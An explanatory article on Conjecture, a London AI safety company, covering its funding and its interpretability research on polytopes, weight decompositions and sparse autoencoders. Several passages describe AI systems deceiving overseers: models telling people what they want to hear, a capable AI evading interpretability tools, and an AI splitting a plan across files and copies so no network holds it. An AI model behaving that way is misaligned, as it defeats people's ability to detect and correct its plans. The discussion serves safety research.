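# Conjecture: from interpretability research to cognitive emulation and campaigning, and what investor funding had to do with it

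## What was Conjecture, and how was it paid for?

Conjecture was a for-profit company in London that worked on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022. Four years later Leahy, its chief executive, announced that it was winding down. The company first studied the insides of neural networks, then turned to designing AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. Meanwhile, Leahy spent more and more of his time campaigning for limits on AI. Conjecture got most of its money from private investors, whereas many research groups in the field rely on grants from philanthropists. Its history therefore bears on whether the source of a research group's money affects what the group works on and when it changes course.

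### EleutherAI and the founders

Leahy and Black came to Conjecture from EleutherAI, which the EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022) calls "a decentralized collective of volunteer researchers". They had started it with Leo Gao in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that the company OpenAI had built and kept private. EleutherAI's volunteers released a series of models that anyone could download: GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, a month before Conjecture began. Most of them did this alongside their jobs. Leahy was a machine-learning engineer at the German company Aleph Alpha. Alfour, by contrast, had run Marigold, a firm that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

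The founders' work at EleutherAI had given them experience in training language models of that size, which few people outside the large companies had. It had also left them worried about openness. When Leahy announced the company on the forum LessWrong, in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), a reader asked why it would keep its results private by default when EleutherAI was known for giving its work away. Leahy replied that a public community had found it hard to handle infohazards, meaning findings that could do damage if they spread, such as a trick for making AI more powerful. He argued that publication should be a deliberate choice because it cannot be undone. The two organisations stayed separate, and he and Black continued to help run EleutherAI when they had time.

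### Neurons, alignment and interpretability

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1 turns inputs of 3 and 4 into a total of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. If the inputs are 1 and 5, the total is 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

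The weights are numbers that an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the network's predictions. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with every new piece of text. GPT-NeoX-20B has about 20 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

This matters for alignment, which Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* explains as making sure that powerful AI agents pursue the goals people give them without causing harm. A model trained to tell the truth about what it is doing may instead learn to tell people what they want to hear, because the training rewards answers that people believe to be true. Interpretability researchers look for evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Those working on mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes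 by studying its internal parts, for instance by finding which inputs activate a given neuron and what later layers do with the result.

### The launch and the first research programme

Conjecture was incorporated on 9 March 2022, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a commercial copy of the British company register. Leahy said it had been in preparation for nearly a year by then. In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) said it started with three founders and five early employees, but Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, remembered a group of seven.

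Conjecture introduced itself to the public on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). The founders expected artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to arrive soon. They also mostly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining general ability. They therefore concluded that the first such system would probably resemble the language models of the day, and that alignment research should deal with those models.

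They proposed three lines of work, only one of which was interpretability. They wanted interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, which set them somewhat apart from researchers who traced small circuits of neurons in detail. For this research, they suggested finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, using one language model to label the neurons of another, and studying how a model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

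The company also wanted to do theoretical research that treated a model like GPT-3 as a simulator, which can write as many different characters, rather than as an agent with its own goals. On this view, asking what the model wants makes little sense, because the same model can continue a physicist's lecture or a swindler's letter depending on how the text begins. The remaining line of research, on the history and philosophy of alignment, consisted of comparing existing approaches and revisiting ideas that people had dropped too early. Adam Shimi, one of the first employees, would also run an incubator for independent researchers.

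Conjecture originally planned to bet on several approaches. It did not begin as an interpretability lab that had promised its backers interpretability results, which matters when judging its later change of direction.

### Why a company and not a charity?

Conjecture argued in the announcement that a company with products could take in investment quickly and keep its freedom to do research. It said that it would have many possible investors and could pick those who supported its mission. It could also offer researchers security for years at a time, and the founders would keep complete control.

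Leahy was more specific the next day in the question-and-answer thread *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, which adamShimi (2022) opened. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, objected that donors sympathetic to AI safety seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of effort to build and maintain, and that profitable AI products tend to speed up the race between companies.

Leahy answered that donors' grants came with more hurdles and strings than money from the "laissez-faire" investors he had met in Silicon Valley. He said grantmakers were good at giving small and medium sums, but few were interested in giving the eight-digit sum Conjecture wanted at once for unusual research by an unproven team. To keep product work from distracting the researchers, a separate team would build software on top of the company's internal models. He also thought the race would not be a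 problem, because existing models already allowed so many products that Conjecture would not need to push the technology forward.

The last two answers were forecasts. Leahy had no product yet, and he said in the same thread that the company would try out prototypes after some months of building infrastructure. The answer about donors is better evidence because it describes the founders' experience of looking for money. It is still one side's account, and Conjecture later spent much of 2022 asking those same donors for funds.

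The choice depended heavily on scale and speed. Leahy wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many small teams working on alignment in parallel. Part of the money would also go to training large models in-house. He contrasted this with Redwood Research, a nonprofit with similar interests that he believed worked with models others had published. He said Conjecture would change its strategy if donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work. If the founders had expected advanced AI to arrive later and investors had been stricter, Conjecture might never have chosen this route. The founders' beliefs about AI therefore came before the investors and help explain why Conjecture took their money. Any later change that looks like an effect of that money could also have come from those beliefs.

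### The investors and the sums

Conjecture said that it had "VC backing" and named seven people:

- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor and co-founder of a start-up accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos, the cryptocurrency on which Alfour had worked
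- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022

Calling Conjecture "venture-funded" is only partly accurate. A venture capital fund invests other people's money and has to return it with a profit, usually within about ten years. Conjecture's named backers were wealthy individuals who answered to nobody else for the money they invested. Someone investing a personal fortune can wait longer for a return, care about the cause, or accept losing the money. The announcement said "among others", so the unnamed investors may have included funds.

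The amount the investors gave is harder to establish. The launch announcement contains no figure. The job site Welcome to the Jungle lists two rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, without a source. The first round would have come before the company legally existed. Investors sometimes commit money early, but the timing is a reason to treat the listing with caution.

As a rough check, Endole's figures from the accounts show that Conjecture owed about £21.1 million at the end of 2023 and only £376,000 a year later. Its cash fell by just £4.8 million over that year, to £2.86 million, so it can hardly have paid the debt off. Start-ups often take early investment in a form that counts as debt until it converts into shares, and a conversion would produce this pattern. So would creditors giving up their claims, and the published summary does not give the cause. Whatever the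 cause, investors are the most likely source of such a sum for a company with 25 employees. If nearly all of it was theirs, they had put in about £20 million ($25 million) by the end of 2023. A total in the low tens of millions of dollars fits all of this evidence, though any more exact figure would be a guess.

### Equity and grants

Investors who buy equity own part of the company. Their shares pay off if the company grows in value and they can sell, or if it makes a profit and distributes it. They want to see growth, or signs that it is coming, but they do not normally choose which experiments the company runs. They have formal power through votes and board seats. When their money runs out, the company must earn its own, persuade investors to put in more, find a buyer, or close.

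A philanthropic donor gets no ownership stake and expects no money back. The donor expects the organisation to do the work described in its proposal, and may restrict a grant to one purpose. Donors rarely sit on the board or vote. Their influence comes mostly from being able to decline to renew a grant when the organisation next applies.

Conjecture's founders had negotiated terms that left investors little formal power. In the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Leahy wrote that the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and intended to keep both indefinitely. Leahy held the board's only seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. Black was also a registered director until December 2023, after which Leahy was the only one. When asked whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial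 interests, Leahy replied that he had been open with investors about control, but did not address the legal point.

Formally, the investors could not order a change of research direction, but they could refuse to fund another round. Leahy said in 2022 that they wanted progress more than profit and would see no sense in the company settling on one product so early. This gave Conjecture considerable freedom to choose its direction, but only until its initial funding ran out.

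Conjecture is naturally compared with groups that depended on Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Conjecture also received some of its money. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 for office space and operations for the London part of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. It gave another $245,000 to support the programme's next London stay, and recommended $223,569 for ARENA, a course for research engineers. The three grants total about $926,000. All of this was for training other people, so Conjecture could not count on it to pay for its own research.

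### Turning points

- **March 2022.** The founders registered the company and began work with a handful of employees. The public announcement followed on 8 April.
- **November 2022.** Less than two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It decided to concentrate on a single research agenda and to put more work into products.
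- **February 2023.** The company proposed cognitive emulation, a plan for AI systems that reason in human-like steps, as its new main direction. Longterm Wiki's copy of its research index dates the proposal to 25 February.
- **Late 2023.** Leahy took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit in November and worked with the campaign group ControlAI to press for a pause in AI development. Black resigned as a director on 20 December.
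- **December 2024.** Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software".
- **March 2026.** Leahy announced that Conjecture was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director.

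## What did its interpretability research find?

Conjecture published most of its interpretability research in the second half of 2022. Its researchers wanted to find the right units for describing a network's computation, since single neurons, the obvious choice, often have no single meaning. They tried the regions into which a network divides its inputs, the main directions of its weight matrices, and a learned dictionary of features. The dictionary method was by far the most influential, although at the time it worked properly only on artificial data. The company's best-known piece, the essay *Simulators*, came from its separate theoretical programme.

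### Neurons with several meanings

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. This has often worked in image classifiers. One group understood a set of curve-detecting neurons well enough to write replacements by hand, and the network did almost as well with the replacements.

Other neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Seeing that one is active is not enough to tell which of these things it is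 responding to.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is any property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is about law. Suppose a network has to record three features in only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, a later neuron multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the products.

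If only the first feature is present, the stored point is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU, the function that turns negative totals into zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. If the first two features are present together, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two features register at only half strength. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. Both stored numbers are polysemantic, because each depends on more than one feature.

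*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that networks do learn to store features in this way. Small ReLU networks trained on artificial data stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once. This causes interference between features, which the network has to filter out. The result did not establish that large language models work the same way, though most of the field came to assume it. If that assumption is right, the standard statistical methods for finding important directions cannot list all the features, because they return at most as many directions as there are neurons.

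### Dividing the input into regions

By 2022 many researchers had moved from studying single neurons to studying directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In this view, an activation's direction carries its meaning and its length carries only the strength. Black and colleagues argued that direction alone doesn't determine meaning. In a purely linear network, doubling all the activations in a layer would double the final scores and leave the top answer unchanged. But when they scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, even though the direction of the activations was the same.

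Conjecture's researchers proposed describing a network by the regions in which it behaves linearly. A ReLU unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole layer is therefore a linear function, or strictly an affine one because of the constants. The next layer receives linear functions of the original input, so its outputs are also linear in that input once its own pattern is fixed, and the same is true of every later layer.

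A network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and three ReLU units shows what this means. The first unit's total is *x*, the second's is *y*, and the third's is *x* + *y* − 1. The network's output is the first unit's value plus the second's minus twice the third's. Each unit switches between off and on at a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions. In the table, 1 means that a unit is on and 0 that it is off.

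| Units on or off | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | *x* and *y* both negative | 0 |
| 100 | *x* positive, *y* negative, sum below 1 | *x* |
| 010 | *x* negative, *y* positive, sum below 1 | *y* |
| 110 | both positive, sum below 1 | *x* + *y* |
| 101 | *x* positive, *y* negative, sum above 1 | 2 − *x* − 2*y* |
| 011 | *x* negative, *y* positive, sum above 1 | 2 − 2*x* − *y* |
| 111 | both positive, sum above 1 | 2 − *x* − *y* |

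Three units have eight on-off patterns, but 001 cannot occur, because two negative numbers never add up to more than 1. That leaves seven, and no other choice of weights gives more. One line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it adds two more. A third line crosses the other two at two points at most, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The total is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, or fewer if any lines are parallel or all three meet at one point.

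The example also reproduces the scaling problem. At the point (0.25, 0.25) the output is 0.5. Doubling the input to (0.5, 0.5) doubles the output to 1, as it would in a linear network. Doubling the input again to (1, 1) moves it into region 111, and the output falls to 0.

A region with flat sides like these is called a polytope, and the row of ones and zeros that identifies it is its spline code. Crossing a boundary switches a single unit on or off, so the codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit. The number of differing digits therefore gives a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. Theorists had described ReLU networks in this way since at least 2010. Black and colleagues wanted to use this geometry to interpret large models, where few researchers had paid it attention. They suggested that the natural unit of meaning was a group of nearby polytopes,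 and they derived three predictions from this.

They first predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions, each with only one meaning. To test this, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small and used a clustering algorithm to group nearby points. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as one kind of animal, strings of DNA letters, or a particular emotional state. Clusters of spline codes gave similar results, even though a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

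From this they concluded that polytopes are less polysemantic than neurons. The evidence is thin, because they judged the clusters by eye and reported no score for comparison. They also expected any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to find clusters with one meaning, so the clusters are weak evidence that polytope boundaries matter. The 64 directions they extracted from the fourth layer of GPT2-small with an ordinary method also mostly had a single meaning.

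The prediction about boundaries had better support. If a network uses its nonlinear units to keep different things apart, there should be more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1. They divided the number of digits that differed between two spline codes by the distance between the activations, so that distance alone would not make a pair count as separated. Boundaries were denser between classes than within them. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* was about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show the difference, which suggests that training produced it.

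They also expected the network to change its answer where a scaled activation crossed many boundaries, which was only partly right. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the normal activation and zero. When they scaled activations up, the network often changed its answer where there were few boundaries.

Polytopes are hard to work with because their number grows exponentially as neurons are added, and a direction has a consistent meaning only locally, not throughout the space. The approach is even harder to apply to modern language models. Many of them replace ReLU with smooth functions, which blur the boundaries, and use attention, which multiplies together activations from different parts of a text. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains justified these difficulties, and Conjecture soon called the practical use of polytopes negligible. Their result on boundaries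 is a real finding about how one network organises its inputs, but it gave other researchers no new way to find out what a network is computing.

### The main directions of the weights

Later that year, Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried a much simpler method. They studied the model's weights instead of its activations, so they didn't need to run it on any text. A layer's weights form a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into independent steps. Each step measures how far the input lies along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed number (the singular value), and outputs it along another direction.

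For example, the matrix that turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions have singular values of 3 and 1. Every input is a mixture of the two, so together they describe everything the matrix does. A matrix has the most effect along the direction with the largest singular value.

Millidge and Black worked mainly on GPT2-medium, which has 24 blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They decomposed the matrices into and out of the MLPs and the matrix that determines what each head outputs. The resulting directions have as many entries as the vectors the model uses for words, so they could compare each direction with the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments in the model's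 vocabulary and list the closest matches.

Many of the lists had an obvious theme. One head in a late block had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one end of a direction matched words for fire and the other end matched words for ice. Random matrices gave lists without any theme. Millidge and Black labelled 960 MLP directions by hand in about six hours, counting a direction as interpretable if around 70 to 80 percent of its top words fitted one theme. In the later blocks, about 70 to 80 percent of the 50 strongest directions were interpretable. In the earliest blocks most were not, and the strongest direction in a matrix often matched only common words. Deleting a direction from the weights made the model less likely to produce the related words and had much less effect on others.

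This is stronger evidence than the polytope clusters, because the labelling covered a whole class of directions and the deletions tested whether those directions had any effect. The evidence still depended on a subjective threshold. When Millidge and Black used GPT-3 for the labelling to save time, its labels differed from theirs on whether weaker directions were less interpretable than stronger ones.

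Readers raised two further problems. If two singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition cannot separate their directions, since any rotation of the pair fits almost as well, and many of the values in these matrices were close together. A matrix also has a limited number of directions, at most 64 for each head in GPT2-medium, so the method will miss most features if the network stores them in superposition. One reader suggested sparse coding as a remedy, which was the subject of the company's next report.

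Researchers still use singular value decomposition. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes a way to split single attention heads and MLPs into finer parts along singular directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the decomposition to MLP weights as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. It takes less compute because it needs no training.

### Sparse autoencoders

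A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It first turns an activation *x* into a code *c*, a list with one number for each dictionary entry. ReLU keeps these numbers from going below zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction by its number in the code and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

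loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the code, with weight α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct each activation from many entries that mean nothing individually.

Suppose the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct it exactly. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature. Lowering the 5 to 4.95 introduces an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.495, for a slightly lower total of 0.4975. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. If α were 10, the code with the lowest total would be all zeros.

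In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested whether this procedure finds the right features or just a set that reconstructs the data well. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they made artificial activations. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each data point from about five of them on average. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They gave the autoencoder only the data points.

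To score the result, they found the dictionary entry closest in direction to each true feature and recorded the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. The recovery score is the average of these cosines over all true features. For example, three features with best matches of 1, 0.95 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.85.

With suitable settings, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. This surprised Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had thought that it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong features. That did happen when α was too small. But recovery was good for α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true number of features, so a researcher would not need to know that number in advance. Larger dictionaries needed a larger α. Sharkey later said that some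 of the difficulty in finding good settings came from his mistake of dividing the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, which weakened it as the dictionary grew.

The artificial data were fairly easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions. Results on a real language model were much less clear. The three researchers trained a model with six layers, about 31 million weights and a width of 256 on text from Wikipedia, then trained autoencoders on its MLP activations. They could not compute a recovery score, so they relied on indirect signs that had pointed to the right settings on the artificial data. One was entries that never activate, which suggest the dictionary is larger than necessary. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since two that had found the true features should match.

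Neither sign appeared clearly. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive entries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Taken at face value, the lack of inactive entries meant that the model held more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. The report called this "very weak, tentative evidence". Sharkey later regretted printing the number because many readers took it seriously. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. A small follow-up in April 2023 supported this suspicion, as plots from a far smaller language model looked much more like those from the artificial data.

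The report showed that a very simple method could undo superposition under favourable conditions. It did not identify the meaning of any feature in a language model. If the estimate was even roughly right, extracting the features of a large model might take more resources than training it. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". Two months before Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, its interpretability researchers thus had a technical reason to consider designing understandable models instead of decoding existing ones.

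### What became of the method

Two groups took sparse autoencoders further in 2023. Sharkey supervised one, whose paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reported that dictionary features were on average easier to interpret than neurons or the directions that other methods produced. The other group, at Anthropic, split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model into dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. Anthropic later applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4.

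Conjecture made a real but limited contribution to this work. Anthropic's researchers had said in comments on the report that they were already working on something very similar. Sharkey estimates that the report brought the work on superposition forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought that the two follow-up projects partly vindicated the company's decision to publish rough results early.

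Researchers' opinion of the method became much less favourable in 2025. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores were about the same for trained language models as for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

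In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of the kind of test Conjecture had used. They still measured how closely each true feature matched its nearest dictionary entry, but put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. They also made some features far more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four modern autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although these designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each input, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none.

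These numbers show how much Conjecture's result depended on easy data, but they do not overturn it, because the test left out the simple penalty that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used. Plascencia (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using artificial features whose occurrences overlap systematically. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly but never recovered the full set of features. The best matches typically had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, well short of the 0.95 that counted as recovery.

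Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, comparing normal ones with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at random values or kept the dictionary close to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. On a test of editing a model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normal ones. The dictionaries kept near their starting point could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning, so the comparison is a little less damning than it sounds. But the scores clearly can't be used to tell a good dictionary from a poor one.

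An autoencoder can also fail in less obvious ways, by splitting one concept across several entries or by letting a specific entry absorb a general one. The entry for cities might not activate on the word "Paris", for example, because the entry for Paris already covers it. Someone who saw that the city entry was inactive would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered a city.

The most complete assessment so far is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. It found that much of the disagreement comes from treating different achievements as the same. A feature can have a clear description but play no part in the model's decision. It can also be useful for controlling the model without explaining how the model normally works, because editing it may change the answer through a route the model would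 not otherwise use.

Simpler tools often outperform sparse autoencoders when the goal is known in advance. In one benchmark the survey covers, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Shifting its activations along the average difference between languages scored 84.5, while the same technique with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder features may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe when researchers know what they are looking for. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when researchers do not yet know which features matter and want a vocabulary they can reuse for many questions.

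Anthropic has used them in roughly that way. Its researchers used autoencoder features in the safety report that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4.6, and found the relevant ones by comparing the model's activations on contrasting prompts. But in June 2026 Anthropic described the method as unwieldy. Even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words rather than safety. Its researchers have been experimenting with averaging activations over a whole turn of a conversation to reduce the number. As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for searching inside a model, but they have not produced the full list of a model's features that researchers hoped for in 2022.

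Even a complete list might not ensure safety. In 2022 Sharkey also wrote a post about how a capable AI could get around interpretability methods even if research on them went well. For example, if developers kept retraining a model until their tools found nothing wrong, they might end up with a model whose dangerous plans the tools could not detect.

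## Why did it stop making interpretability its main work?

Conjecture's leaders first lost confidence in their interpretability research because they thought it was too slow to matter before advanced AI arrived. They published this view in November 2022, three months before they named a new main direction. Leahy's stronger claim, that most interpretability research would probably do more harm than good, became public only after the change, so the earlier reason is the better guide to the decision. The timing is still puzzling, because the company's most influential interpretability result came out after its leaders published their doubts but before they changed direction.

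### The verdict of November 2022

The three founders and their colleague Chris Scammell published the retrospective on 23 November 2022. They expected AGI so soon that research that would be good progress in an ordinary science could still come too late. By that standard, Conjecture had found no new methods that made neural networks more interpretable.

They measured progress in interpretability by "affordances", meaning concrete things a discovery lets researchers do that they could not do before. A technique for removing one false belief from a model without disturbing the rest would count as progress, but a new way of describing the model would not until somebody found a use for it. The four rated the practical value of the polytope work as negligible because it provided no affordances, and they thought they had spent too long polishing it. They similarly complained that the post on how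 a capable AI might get around interpretability tools dealt with concepts and solved no technical problem.

The test suits a company that expects to have little time, but it undervalues basic research, which often becomes useful only when someone else builds on it. Anthropic's work on toy models of superposition didn't provide a tool for interpreting language models either, but it prompted Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders.

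Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, broadly agreed with the verdict, commenting that he did not think Conjecture had done anything to "cut at the hard core of alignment". But he didn't see this as a reason to leave the field. He thought it was full of small problems that one person could work on for a day and write up in a rough but useful blog post, and he wanted Conjecture and others to publish many more such posts.

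### Simulators, epistemology and Refine

The founders were equally critical of their other research. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, set out the company's view of language models as simulators. It was popular, but Conjecture reported that experienced researchers with their own intuitions about these models had not found it helpful, and that months of work had produced one main result. The epistemology team, which studied how alignment research could make progress, had mostly pointed to the hard part of the problem without solving any of it.

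Adam Shimi set up the Refine incubator to produce researchers with radically different research agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published the day after the retrospective, he counted no successes among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. A third was still working out an agenda, another had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training first. Shimi partly blamed his recruitment, since he had advertised on the websites and chat groups that alignment researchers already used and had attracted people with similar backgrounds. The participants published about 25 posts and all said they would highly recommend the programme, but Shimi decided against a second round. He had come to think that training others to find new directions left the hardest question, what would solve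 alignment, to somebody else.

All the main lines of research had received much the same verdict, so the verdict alone cannot explain why interpretability lost its place.

### Three months of mixed signals

In the retrospective, Conjecture also announced that its researchers would replace long projects with much shorter cycles and publish rougher results sooner. It reported that this change had already helped the interpretability team in particular, which had "learned more in the last 2 months than the first 6". One reader, Alex Flint, doubted that alignment needed speed. He thought the people who had made real progress had done so by staring at the problem for a long time.

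The founders also decided to concentrate on a single agenda because, they said, funding was limited. That explains why they narrowed their research, but not how they chose what to keep. At that point they still meant to keep interpretability, and were drafting a plan to combine it with epistemology, research tools and the study of language models.

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared a month later. By the founders' own test, it was a better result than the polytopes, because it gave other researchers a procedure they could run. In a later post, *Replication*, outside researchers reported that they had repeated the experiment on artificial data and published their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic repeated it too. The method had not yet worked clearly on a real language model, which may be why it did not change the founders'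 minds.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up only briefly. *Minor sparse coding update* dates the new work mainly to January and February 2023. They released the slides at the end of April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, explaining that they had not had much time for the project. By the time outsiders replicated the experiment, all three had left Conjecture. They may have left because the company was changing direction, or their leaving may have made the change easier. Neither they nor the company explained this in the posts about the work.

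On 25 February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* presented the design programme as the company's "new primary safety proposal and research direction". It objected to building powerful systems that nobody understands, but did not argue against interpretability. It listed Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, among the people who had proposed similar ideas. Nothing the company had published by then described interpretability as harmful overall.

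### Leahy's argument that interpretability could do harm

Leahy made that argument in a talk at MIT in March 2023 and posted a summary on LessWrong on 29 August. He said in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023) that the research would "by default" probably be "net dangerous", and gave two main reasons, one technical and one political.

The technical reason was that an AGI would do much of its thinking outside the network. Suppose an AI writes half a plan in a file, and a copy of it reads the file the next day and adds the other half. Neither network ever contains the whole plan. To predict what the AI would do, a researcher would also have to understand its files, its tools and the people it dealt with. Leahy added that such a system would keep learning and reflect on its own thinking. Last week's analysis of the network might no longer apply, so the researcher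 would also need a theory of how it learns.

Leahy's political reason was that most interpretability research would make AI more capable without leading anyone to supervise it better. If researchers discover why a model is bad at arithmetic, the company that owns it can fix the fault and sell a better product. But the company may have no reason to act on signs that the model deceives its users, because that would mean delaying the product. Leahy thought AI companies had neither the incentives nor the structure to turn down improvements in capability or to accept monitoring.

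He qualified this considerably, since much of his pessimism came from AI developers' lack of coordination and the risks of publishing while they raced each other. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but very early science. He also called it a tool for "safety-washing" that, for the time being, did more to make Anthropic look safe than to reduce the risk of human extinction.

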